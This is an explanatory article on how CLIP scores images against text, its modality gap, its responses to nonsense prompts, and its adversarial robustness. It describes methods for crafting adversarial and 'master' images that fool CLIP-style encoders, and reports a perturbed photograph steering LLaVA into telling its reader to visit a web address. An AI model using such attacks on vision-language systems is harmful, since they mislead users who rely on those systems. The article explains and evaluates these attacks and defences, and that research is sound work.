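# CLIP's responses to nonsense prompts and its adversarial robustness

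## How CLIP matches images to text, and what an adversarial attack is

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training) is a neural network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. OpenAI released it in 2021, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. A photograph of a dog will normally score higher with the text "a dog" than with "a cat", even though the network has had no special training on dogs. Other groups have since built many networks with the same design, known as "CLIP-style models".

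The text can be anything, including nonsense. A computer search can find an image that looks like noise to a person but that CLIP matches very strongly to a string of random letters. As with most image classifiers, a change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can also make CLIP pick the wrong label. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) attributes this weakness to the number of images that a network accepts for any label. Nearly all of those images look like noise to a person, and there are so many that, on this account, every photograph has one close by. The paper's experiments with CLIP used a gibberish prompt as a control. Whether the argument works for CLIP depends a good deal on how "accepts" and "close by" are defined numerically.

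### The match score

CLIP has two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a prompt into a vector of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP models of several sizes. Salvatore and colleagues used ViT-B/32 for their full-size images. This vision transformer cuts a picture of 224×224 pixels into 49 square patches, each 32 pixels wide, and produces a vector of 512 numbers.

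Since both vectors have 512 entries, one can treat them as arrows in the same 512-dimensional space and measure the angle between them. The match score is the cosine of that angle, the cosine similarity:

cos(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

Here x is the image, t is the prompt, and f and g are the two encoders. The dot multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the vectors' directions. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

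These angles mean nothing until the model is trained. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the model computes all N × N cosine similarities, of which N belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatched ones. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the N captions as options, and each caption as a question with the N images as options. It falls when the true pairs score higher relative to the mismatched ones, which is why the model's name includes "contrastive".

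The objective rewards a true pair for scoring higher than the other options in its batch, not for reaching any particular cosine similarity. The loss also covers only images and captions from the training data, which presumably include very few images of pure noise and not many strings of random letters, so the score CLIP gives such a pair is a by-product of training on other things.

A user can turn CLIP into a classifier by writing a prompt for each label ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on) and picking the label whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity with the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on labelled examples. According to the code repository for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs without using any of ImageNet's 1.28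 million labelled examples.

Getting probabilities out of the cosines takes one more step, the softmax. It multiplies each cosine by a scale s, takes the exponential, and divides by the total over all the prompts on the list:

p(k | x) = exp(s · cos(x, tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(x, tⱼ))

Radford and colleagues trained s along with the model's other parameters, starting it at about 14 (a temperature, 1/s, of 0.07) and capping it at 100. OpenAI says the released models return cosine similarities "times 100", so s evidently ended training at or very near the cap.

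Multiplying the cosines by s = 100 before the softmax turns small differences between them into large differences in probability. In the repository's worked example, ViT-B/32 compares one image with the prompts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and returns probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. These probabilities imply that the cosine for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than the cosine for "a dog". With s = 1, the same three cosines would have given roughly 35% for the diagram and 33% for each of the animals. CLIP can therefore give a prompt a softmax probability near 100% even when its cosine with the image is not high.

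Some newer models also compute the cosine but use it differently. SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, multiplies the cosine by a learned scale, adds a learned constant and applies a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, without comparing the caption with others.

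### Images as points in a cube

An image is also a list of numbers. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A 32×32 image has 3,072 values and a 224×224 image has 150,528. If each value gets its own axis, every image with D values is a point in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The all-black image is at one corner, the all-white image is at the opposite corner, and a uniform mid-grey image is in the centre. A point picked at random from the cube looks like coloured static.

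Distances in this cube get large because it has so many axes. The squared difference between two independent random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. The squared Euclidean distance between two images is the sum of these squared differences over all D axes, so for two random images it averages D/6. That is 512 for the small images, a figure that Salvatore and colleagues use as a reference for scale, and 25,088 for the large ones.

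The image encoder turns 150,528 numbers into 512, so many very different images must have nearly the same vector. Some of them probably don't look like anything to a person. Attacks depend on how close any of these images is to a given photograph, which we can't infer from the input and output sizes alone.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is a real image that someone has changed slightly so that the model mislabels it. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change. It is usually the most that any single pixel value may move, which mathematically is a limit on the L∞ norm of the change. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers state budgets in those units, and a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps. Salvatore and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32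 images in ten classes. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) use 2/255 and 4/255 on larger images, and describe 4/255 as standard for ImageNet.

Schlarmann and colleagues define adversarial images exactly for CLIP's zero-shot classifier. Given a photograph x with the correct label y, an image z is adversarial if the highest-scoring prompt for z belongs to a label other than y, no pixel value in z differs from its counterpart in x by more than ε, and z is still a valid image. The attacker changes only the image, not the prompts. The wrong prompt's cosine with z can be low, as long as it is higher than the right prompt's. In the diagram example above, closing a gap of 0.055 would be enough.

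The standard way to look for z is a projected gradient attack. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel value would affect the model's score, and moves the image a small step in the direction that most favours a wrong label. If the step breaks the budget or leaves the cube, the attacker moves the image back to the nearest permitted point (this is the projection), and then repeats the process. Salvatore and colleagues search for their noise-like images with the same kind of step, but they start from random noise instead of a photograph and project only onto the cube, so the image doesn't have to stay near its starting point.

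Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count a correctly labelled image as robust if all of them fail. A better attack might have succeeded, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Salvatore and colleagues use AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks also used to score models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers.

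A stronger attack gives a tighter bound. Schlarmann and colleagues start with an attack that takes little compute because it runs at reduced numerical precision, then rerun it at higher precision, which makes it stronger, on the images that survive. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several image encoders under a fairly gentle test, with ten gradient steps at a perturbation budget of 1/255. A robust accuracy figure means very little without its budget and attack, and figures from different papers are often not comparable.

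### Budgets as distances

An attack's budget, ε, limits the change to each pixel value separately, whereas Salvatore and colleagues measure the squared Euclidean distance from an image to the set of accepted images. If all D pixel values change by ε, the squared distance between the original and perturbed images is D × ε², the largest the budget allows.

| Image size | Pixel values (D) | Budget (ε) | Largest squared distance within the budget | Average squared distance between two random points |
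|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 3.0 | 512 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 1/255 | 2.3 | 25,088 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 2/255 | 9.3 | 25,088 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 37 | 25,088 |

Squaring the distances exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Without squaring, the 8/255 budget on a small image allows a move of up to about 1.7, roughly a thirteenth of the 22.6 between two random points. For 4/255 on a large image, the fraction is about one twenty-sixth.

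The conversion also works in only one direction. An image at a squared distance of more than 3.0 from a small photograph is outside the 8/255 budget, but an image at a smaller distance may be outside it too. For example, switching three pixel values from 0 to 1 gives a squared distance of exactly 3 but moves each value about thirty times further than the budget allows. Nearby accepted images can therefore explain attacks at 8/255 only if they lie within a squared distance of about 3.0 of ordinary photographs, and even that isn't sufficient. A squared distance of 50 is small compared with 512 but still far outside the budget.

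### CLIP-style models in current use

The original CLIP is more than five years old, but its design is still widely used. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's current family, which comes in four sizes, with image encoders of 86 million to about 1 billion parameters. In the paper's comparison, the largest SigLIP 2 model labels 85.0% of ImageNet test photographs correctly without further training, against 75.5% for the ViT-L/14 version of the original CLIP. These accuracies are for unaltered photographs and don't measure robustness to attacks. Meta has Meta CLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) describes the core version of the Perception Encoder as a CLIP-style pair of encoders trained on about 2.3 billion image-text pairs.

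The robustness of these models matters mainly because they serve as the image encoders of larger vision-language models. The encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*). An attacker who can distort the encoder's output can therefore often control the text that the larger model produces. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two openly available vision-language models, use the original CLIP as their encoder, and *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) pairs SigLIP 2 with Qwen3 language models. When Schlarmann and colleagues altered a street photograph within a budget of 4/255, LLaVA responded with an instruction to visit a particular web address instead of a description. They stopped the attack by replacing CLIP with an encoder that they had trained to resist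 such changes, without altering the rest of LLaVA.

Some recent models don't have this weak point, or at least not in the same place, because they have no separate image encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) covers several of them, including Gemma 4 12B, although the larger Gemma 4 26B-A4B still has a separate encoder.

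## What it means for CLIP to be confident

CLIP's confidence that an image matches a prompt can mean either the cosine similarity between the image and that prompt alone, or the prompt's softmax probability, which is its share of the total probability across all the prompts on a list. A claim that CLIP "confidently" matches static to the word "cat" means little until we know which number it refers to.

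### The softmax share depends on the list

If a list has only one prompt, the softmax divides exp(s · cos) by itself, so the prompt gets 100% for every image. Salvatore and colleagues' control prompt, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", gets 100% for a photograph of a dog, a blank image and static when it is the only prompt on the list.

With two prompts, the shares depend only on the difference between the two cosines. If the cosines are 0.28 and 0.25, multiplying by a scale of 100 turns the difference of 0.03 into 3. Since e³ is about 20, the first prompt gets 95% and the second 5%. Cosines of 0.08 and 0.05 would give the same shares. With more prompts, the same lead gives a smaller share. A prompt that leads each of 999 others by 0.03 gets only 2%, and it would need a lead of about 0.09 to reach 90%.

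*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) compares an image of random noise with the titles of ten famous paintings, using a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. The noise scored 0.18 with "Mona Lisa" and between 0.12 and 0.16 with the other nine titles. All of these cosines are low, but a softmax over the ten titles would give "Mona Lisa" a share of roughly 78% (the published scores are rounded). The same noise scored 0.28 with the prompt "Random noise image". Adding that prompt to the list would cut the share of "Mona Lisa" to almost nothing without changing its cosine.

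### Photographs whose label is missing

A zero-shot classifier always picks one of the prompts on its list, even when none of them fits. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects CLIP and five similar models. They tested the models on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs twice, first with all 1,000 ImageNet labels on the list and then with the photograph's correct label removed. Every answer in the second run is therefore wrong, and the test is whether a low confidence score reveals the error.

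The softmax share did not reliably separate CLIP's correct answers from its wrong ones. With the full list, CLIP got 62.1% of the photographs right. Miller and colleagues pooled these correct answers with the 50,000 wrong ones from the second run and tested cut-offs on the softmax share. A cut-off that kept 95% of the correct answers also accepted about 34,000 wrong ones, so only 46.2% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 38% if every answer were accepted. A cut-off strict enough for 95% of the accepted answers to be correct kept only 3.4% of CLIP's correct answers.

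The raw cosine did worse on both tests, with 42.5% and 0.1%. For spotting a missing label, a prompt's lead over the other prompts was more informative than its own score, though neither was good enough to rely on. This result counts against treating the cosine as CLIP's real confidence and the softmax as a distortion of it.

There is little reason to expect a prompt such as "none of these" to catch images that fit no other prompt. CLIP computes each cosine from the image and one prompt, so a poor fit with the other prompts can't raise the cosine for "none of these". The closest case that Miller and colleagues tested is ViLD, an object detector built on CLIP, which has a "background" prompt for regions that match no label. At a softmax cut-off that kept 95% of its correct detections, only 7.5% of the accepted detections were correct.

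They also tried adding random strings of two to eight characters, such as "braxl", to the classifiers' lists, and counted an image as "unknown" if it matched one of these strings best. With 2,500 strings on CLIP's list, about 15,000 of the 50,000 photographs whose correct label was missing matched a random string best. A meaningless string can evidently match an ordinary photograph better than any of the 999 remaining labels does. Some photographs also matched a string better than their correct label, which lowered accuracy with the full list from 62.1% to 57.3%. The tradeoff was better for some other models. ImageBind's errors on photographs with a missing label fell by more than half, while its accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points.

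A longer list of real words didn't help either. When Miller and colleagues added nouns related to the ImageNet labels, the models got worse both at naming photographs and at rejecting those whose label was missing from the list.

### Raw similarity and the threshold of 0.6

For ordinary image classifiers, Salvatore and colleagues define a class's "perceptual manifold" as the set of all images that the model assigns to that class with a softmax probability above 0.9. (The set need not be a manifold in the mathematical sense.) For CLIP, they instead require a raw cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between image and prompt. This score doesn't depend on a list of candidate prompts, so they can treat a gibberish prompt like any other.

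The paper reports that natural images typically score only about 0.3 with a vague prompt that describes them, such as "an image of a cat". White noise scores about 0.25 with the same prompts, and about 0.17 with long and very specific ones. If 0.3 is typical, a threshold of 0.6 excludes ordinary photographs of cats from CLIP's perceptual manifold for "cat".

Salvatore and colleagues chose a high threshold to keep the concept separate from background noise. They are right that a low one wouldn't work, because typical static would count as a cat at 0.25, and 0.3 is only slightly higher. But this only supports a threshold somewhat above the noise level. A threshold of 0.4 would also have excluded untouched static, and the three figures give no particular reason to choose 0.6.

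Every image that scores above 0.6 also scores above 0.3, the level of real photographs. If an enormous number of images score above 0.6, at least that many score above 0.3, so using the higher threshold doesn't inflate the count.

The interpretation is harder to defend. Salvatore and colleagues compare the set with natural images of the same concept to measure how far the model's concept of a cat differs from a person's. This makes sense for a standard classifier, which often gives a correctly labelled photograph a probability of 95% or more, so the photographs are mostly inside the set. For CLIP, the set consists of images that match the prompt far better than real cats do. The set of images that CLIP would label "cat" is different, because an image may need a cosine of only 0.3 or less to get that label, depending on the other prompts. Robust classifiers have a milder version of CLIP's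 problem, since they tend to give correctly labelled photographs a probability of 60–70%.

### Why a photograph and its caption score so low

A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, which is surprisingly close to a right angle for a photograph and a text that describes it. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP places images and texts in two separate regions of their shared space, and named this separation the modality gap.

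For 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection, with all vectors scaled to length 1, the centre of the photograph vectors was 0.82 away from the centre of the caption vectors. Vectors of the same kind were much closer together, with an average cosine of 0.47 between two photographs and 0.51 between two captions. So two photographs picked at random usually have a higher cosine with each other than a photograph has with its own caption.

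These figures also imply an average cosine of about 0.15 between a photograph and a random caption, so 0.3 is a good score. At a scale of 100, a cosine higher by 0.15 multiplies a caption's weight in the softmax by e¹⁵, or about 3 million. A true caption at 0.3 would get more than 99% of the total weight even against 10,000 wrong captions at 0.15. Pushing true pairs towards a cosine of 1 would therefore reduce the training loss very little.

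Liang and colleagues trace the gap partly to how the networks start out. A deep network with random weights already maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, even when the inputs are noise, and CLIP's two encoders start with different cones. To see what training adds, they trained small models from scratch on MS-COCO. In one model the gap started at 1.19 and ended at 1.30. In another they nearly removed the gap before training, leaving 0.04, and it grew back to 0.75. When they fine-tuned CLIP with a scale of 10 or 1 instead of 100, the gap shrank a lot or closed.

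Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) simulated an ideal case without the factors proposed in earlier work and still found a gap after training. They attribute it to contrastive training itself and prefer to call it a "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched training pairs, too little training, and an imbalance between the information in images and in captions.

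In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) studied the vectors of ViT-B/32 before they are scaled to unit length. The photographs and captions of MS-COCO lie close to the surfaces of two separate ellipsoids in the 512-dimensional space. The centre of each ellipsoid is about as far from the origin as its vectors typically are from that centre. Two of the 512 entries are enough to tell every photograph vector from every caption vector.

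An embedding's position on its ellipsoid also reflects how common its content is. Levi and Gilboa define a caption's "conformity" as its average cosine similarity to the other captions, and a photograph's as its average cosine similarity to the other photographs. Generic captions such as "A picture of some food on a plate" have high conformity and point in nearly the same direction as the average caption. Unusual captions, such as one about a vintage yellow refrigerator, point further away from it.

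Levi and Gilboa suggest that this helps CLIP with generic captions, which often fit several images in a batch even though the loss counts all but one of those matches as wrong. Placing generic items near the average gives them middling scores with everything, which reduces the penalty. But a common scene can have a very specific caption, and an unusual scene can have a generic one, so the two encoders may need separate regions to place each item correctly. As evidence, Levi and Gilboa moved the photograph ellipsoid towards and away from the origin and found that the loss was lowest near its trained position. This is fairly weak support, since training minimises that same loss and should end near a minimum whatever the reason for the gap. The regrown gap in Liang and colleagues' model is better evidence that training itself favours a gap.

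The geometry may also help to explain why noise scores higher with vague prompts than with specific ones. By Liang and colleagues' figures, a text vector pointing in the average caption's direction would have a mean cosine of about 0.22 with photographs, compared with 0.15 for a typical caption. A vague prompt is presumably close to that direction. This explanation is a guess, because Levi and Gilboa measured conformity only among photographs and among captions. If some images and prompts do score higher with everything, that would also help to explain why the raw cosine did poorly in Miller and colleagues' tests, because the softmax, unlike the raw cosine, cancels whatever an image's cosines with all the prompts have in common.

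### One image that matches many captions

Since caption vectors are bunched together, a single image can in principle match most captions at once. If vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.51 with each other, a vector pointing towards their centre has an average cosine of √0.51, or about 0.71, with them. An image that CLIP placed in the middle of the caption region would therefore score around 0.7 with a typical caption, regardless of what the caption described. Photographs don't score this high because the gap separates their vectors from those of the captions.

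Freiberger and colleagues searched for images that do, and called them CLIPMasterPrints. They took the titles and artists of ten famous paintings as prompts and looked for one image that scored well with all ten. At each step the search tries to raise the lowest of the ten cosines, which stops it from settling on an image that matches a few titles extremely well and ignores the rest. They searched in three ways:

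- Gradient steps from a random image, for 1,000 steps. The result is unrecognisable to a person.
- An evolutionary search through the images that the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can produce. This doesn't need access to CLIP's weights.
- A projected gradient attack on an existing picture, with a budget of 15/255. The result still resembles a natural image, with visible artefacts.

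The real paintings had cosines between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles, while the image from the first search had cosines of 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. Because those ten cosines are almost equal, a softmax over the titles would give none of them much more than about a sixth of the total. For random noise, the softmax gave "Mona Lisa" roughly 78%, though the cosine was only 0.18. A high cosine matters most in image search, where the prompt is fixed and the images are ranked against each other. One such image in a database could come first for many unrelated queries.

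Freiberger and colleagues repeated the searches with 25 ImageNet labels as prompts. They counted how many validation photographs with those labels scored lower than the optimised image. Then they narrowed the modality gap by shifting the image and text vectors partway towards each other, and counted again.

| Search | Cosine with the ten titles | ImageNet photographs outscored | Same image, narrower gap | New image, narrower gap |
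|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps from a random image | 0.54–0.55 | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolutionary search | 0.32–0.38 | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |
| Projected gradient attack on a picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |

The optimised images also worked on the 975 labels that the search hadn't targeted, outscoring between 74% and 89% of the photographs with those labels, depending on the search. Two newer models, BLIP and SigLIP, were vulnerable too.

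The fall to 3.2% or less in the fourth column may be only weak evidence for Freiberger and colleagues' view that the modality gap makes these images possible, because an image tuned this finely to one set of vectors might stop working after almost any change to them. The last column is more informative because the search for those images used the altered model. The new images did much worse than the originals, which supports a link with the gap, but the best of them still beat 63% of the photographs. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, two earlier studies found that narrowing the gap after training can reduce performance on other tasks. Freiberger and colleagues limited the shift to preserve the model's accuracy.

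Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached higher scores in *FoCLIP*. They started from a picture of sunflowers and maximised its average cosine similarity with the same ten titles, while penalising pixel values outside the permitted range and differences between the ten scores. Their best images averaged nearly 0.66 across the titles, and the highest single score was 0.709, for "Mona Lisa".

An average of 0.66 over ten different paintings casts doubt on the threshold of 0.6. Salvatore and colleagues wanted a high threshold partly to ensure "semantic specificity", meaning that an image above it should match the target concept in particular. Yet Chen and colleagues' images typically score above 0.6 with titles that have little in common. Chen and colleagues used a larger CLIP model than the ViT-B/32 that Salvatore and colleagues used in their full-size experiments, so the numbers may not carry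 over exactly. But the captions' average cosine of 0.51 is a reason to expect the same problem in the smaller model. A cosine above 0.6 may partly mean that an image's vector has crossed the gap into the region where captions lie.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that their images depend heavily on colour. Converting them to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2% on average, while the scores of the original photographs fell by only 8.5%. They used this difference to build a detector, which flags an image if greyscale conversion lowers its score enough in both absolute and relative terms. It reached 91% accuracy on photographs from 25 ImageNet classes and optimised versions of them. That figure may be optimistic, since they seem to have tuned the two thresholds on the same images. They also warn that the method may not work for attacks that raise the score only slightly.

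They speculate that CLIP relies too much on colour and neglects shape and texture. The small drop for real photographs doesn't fit this explanation well, because a model that needed colour to recognise a painting or a dog should have trouble with a greyscale copy. The high score seems more likely to come from fine colour patterns that the search produces and the greyscale conversion destroys. Freiberger and colleagues' images are similarly fragile and lose their effect when cropped or partly covered.

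## Kinds of nonsense prompt and what CLIP does with them

CLIP scores how well any prompt matches an image, even if the prompt is nonsense. A prompt has a meaning in CLIP if its cosine similarity is consistently higher with one recognisable kind of image than with others. Some text that no person understands can meet this criterion.

### Why every string gets a vector

Before CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt, a tokeniser cuts it into fragments, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Byte pair encoding builds that vocabulary in advance. It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The single characters stay in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser can split any string.

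CLIP's tokeniser splits each of the four groups of letters in "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" separately. It starts the first group as k, j, d, b, f, k and w, then repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that ranks highest on its stored list of joins, until no remaining pair is on the list. Long runs of these letters are rare in real text, so the result is probably a series of very short fragments. There can be at most 21, one per letter, which is well within the 77-token limit that *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives for CLIP.

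The encoder then turns the whole token sequence into a single vector. It has no separate output for text that makes no sense, and training did not encourage one, because every caption in a batch had a matching image. Even if nonsense produced unusually short vectors, their length would not affect the cosine similarity.

### Strings of random letters

A gibberish string might inherit some meaning from its fragments. Early evidence came from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, which uses CLIP's text vectors. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked it for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and got a picture with garbled writing. When they used the garbled words as prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds, so they suggested that the model had developed its own vocabulary.

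They reported that a longer phrase that seemed to mean bugs produced images of bugs only about half the time, that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" sometimes produced flying insects, and that reliable phrases were hard to find. They conjectured that CLIP's vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" lies close to its vector for "bird", but they could only send prompts to DALL-E 2, not inspect its internals.

Millière (2022) offered a more ordinary explanation in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. Apodidae and Ploceidae are the scientific names of two bird families, and CLIP's tokeniser splits them into fragments, the first of which also occur in "Apoploe". Millière thought this might account for at least part of the effect. He also made up the word "Uccoisegeljaros" from pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL-E 2 drew birds when given it. Others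 of his made-up words contained no obvious piece of a relevant word and only looked like a certain type of name. "Woldenbüchel", for example, produced scenes resembling a German or Austrian village.

This makes the "hidden vocabulary" look like a by-product of spelling. The evidence is fairly weak, because Millière shows sample images without measuring success rates, and an image generator produces an image for any prompt. The effect also depends on the model, since "Farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, which uses a different tokeniser.

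Random letters are a harder case than "Apoploe", which looks like Latin, probably because DALL-E 2 had learned what writing looks like. Fragments such as "kj" presumably occur in captions mostly as parts of codes, usernames and abbreviations, which can accompany any sort of picture, so a string made of them should get much less meaning from its parts. It would still score higher than real labels on some photographs, as the random strings in Miller and colleagues' test did, but a string can do this without meaning anything.

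Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared descriptive texts with random strings more directly in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*. They represented each ImageNet photograph only by its cosine similarities to 1,024 texts, and trained a linear classifier on those numbers. The classifier labelled 71.1% of the test photographs correctly when the texts were descriptive words and phrases, and 65.4% when they were random strings. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors instead labelled 73.1% correctly.

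The image vector in this CLIP model has 1,024 entries, so its cosines with 1,024 text vectors that point in sufficiently varied directions would determine its direction completely, even if none of the texts meant anything. This makes the 65.4% less impressive than it sounds. The gap between random strings and real words is more informative, and it widened from 5.7 points on ordinary photographs to 9.3 on paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Perhaps the vectors of random strings resemble one another too much to capture everything that matters about an image.

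CLIP-style models learn to associate text with pictures of that text written out (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023, *Kiki or Bouba?*), so a gibberish prompt such as "kjdbfkw" might correctly match a photograph of a sign that reads "kjdbfkw".

### Pseudowords and the shapes they suggest

A pseudoword is a made-up word that people can pronounce, such as "kiki" or "bouba". When psychologists show people a spiky shape and a rounded one and ask which is "kiki" and which is "bouba", most call the spiky one "kiki". Alper and Averbuch-Elor tested whether CLIP-style models make the same association.

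"Kiki or Bouba? Sound Symbolism in Vision-and-Language Models" uses 648 three-syllable pseudowords in which the last syllable repeats the first. Half use letters people associate with sharpness (p, t, k, s, h and x, with the vowels e and i), as in "kitaki". The other half use letters people associate with roundness (b, d, g, m, n and l, with the vowels o and u), as in "bodubo". Words in both halves can also contain the neutral vowel a.

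Alper and Averbuch-Elor put each pseudoword into a prompt such as "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object" and computed its text vector with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They did the same with ten sharp adjectives, such as "spiky", and ten round ones, such as "plump". They subtracted the sum of the round adjectives' vectors from the sum of the sharp adjectives' vectors to get a direction from round to sharp, then scored each pseudoword by its vector's cosine with that direction. A random sharp pseudoword outscored a random round one 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure ranged from 75% to 84% with other prompt wordings.

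The ranking of the words "kiki" and "bouba" was less stable. "Kiki" usually ranked as sharper, by 52 percentile points with the main prompt, but the order reversed when the prompt called the thing an "item".

They also had Stable Diffusion, which uses the same text encoder, draw 50 pictures for each pseudoword. When they scored these pictures with CLIP's image encoder, the sharp pseudowords scored higher than the round ones 74% of the time. An algorithm that counts corners found an average of 12.75 per picture for sharp pseudowords and 11.47 for round ones. People matched the pictures to "kiki" and "bouba" correctly 73% of the time, but only 55% of the time for other pseudowords from the two sets, again with chance at 50%. The effect seems real but small.

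Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) later reached a very different conclusion in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*. They tested two versions of the original CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and the other with a vision transformer, on pairs of rounded and jagged shapes, many of them made by joining the same points with either curves or straight lines. They took the label with the highest probability as the model's choice for each shape, and counted a pair as correct only if both shapes got a suitable label. The models got roughly 80% of the pairs right when the labels were real adjectives, but with pseudowords they were mostly at chance and tended to pick the same few labels for every image.

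That last detail weakens the test, because if some labels score higher with all images, they will come first whatever the shape and hide a slight preference for the right one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues chose the top-label method because earlier work had found a small effect with it, not to rule the effect out in advance.

Their second test doesn't have this problem. It puts both shapes in one image, keeps the label the same, and uses Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each region of an image contributes to a score. The model passes if the spiky half contributes more for "kiki" and the round half contributes more for "bouba". Chance is 25%, because both must be right, and neither model reliably beat it with pseudowords. The ResNet version favoured round shapes even with real adjectives, so its failure with pseudowords is weak evidence. The vision transformer's failure is stronger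 evidence, since it passed with adjectives but performed at chance with pseudowords.

Some of the disagreement may come from the models, because Alper and Averbuch-Elor's OpenCLIP model was larger and had different training data. The more important difference is probably what the two studies compared. The 77% result compares text only with text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that it reflects regularities in English spelling, where words for sharp things happen to share letters. Alper and Averbuch-Elor's appendix supports this reading. When they ran the test on four encoders trained only on text, the two larger ones scored 76% and 74%, about the same as CLIP, while the two smaller ones were close to chance.

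A replication in Japanese by Iida and Funakura (2024), which Kouwenhoven and colleagues discuss, is also consistent with this. It found no such effect in Japanese models, although Japanese speakers show a strong one. The letter p counts as sharp in the English test but occurs in several Japanese words for round things, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby).

Spelling regularities can't fully explain the image results, because Stable Diffusion's pictures did differ slightly in shape. The two studies are compatible if a pseudoword's text vector weakly encodes sharpness or roundness. This signal is detectable when averaged over hundreds of words and thousands of pictures, but it is apparently too weak to determine whether CLIP matches a particular word to a particular shape.

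### Random text after a real label

Nonsense can also improve CLIP's accuracy when it follows a real label. Menon and Vondrick used GPT-3 to write descriptors for each label, such as "a round shape" for a waffle. Their method scores an image against several prompts per label, each with a different descriptor, and averages the cosine similarities. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later replaced the descriptors with random words and characters, so that a prompt might read "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m." This version, called WaffleCLIP, normally used 30 random descriptors per label.

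The table gives Roth and colleagues' accuracies for ViT-B/32, along with several ways of scrambling the GPT-3 descriptors.

| Text added to the label | ImageNet | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-3 descriptors written for that label | 63.1% | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| Random GPT-3 descriptors, the same for every label | 62.9% | 58.2% |
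| Random GPT-3 descriptors, drawn separately for each label | 61.4% | 56.8% |
| GPT-3 descriptors written for a different label | 59.6% | 55.0% |

Random text did as well as GPT-3's descriptors. Random characters alone, without any random words, also averaged 58.6%.

The likely reason is the averaging. The average of an image's cosines with 30 prompts equals the dot product of the image's direction with the average of the 30 text directions, so the method in effect replaces a label's single vector with an average. Any one prompt's vector, even that of "A photo of a waffle", reflects both the label and quirks of the wording. Averaging over many wordings keeps the label they share and partly cancels the quirks. Sensible variations in wording work the same way. Roth and colleagues tried 30 handwritten templates, such as "A tattoo of a waffle", which raised average accuracy over eleven datasets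 from 55.0% to 55.6%, compared with 56.3% for random text.
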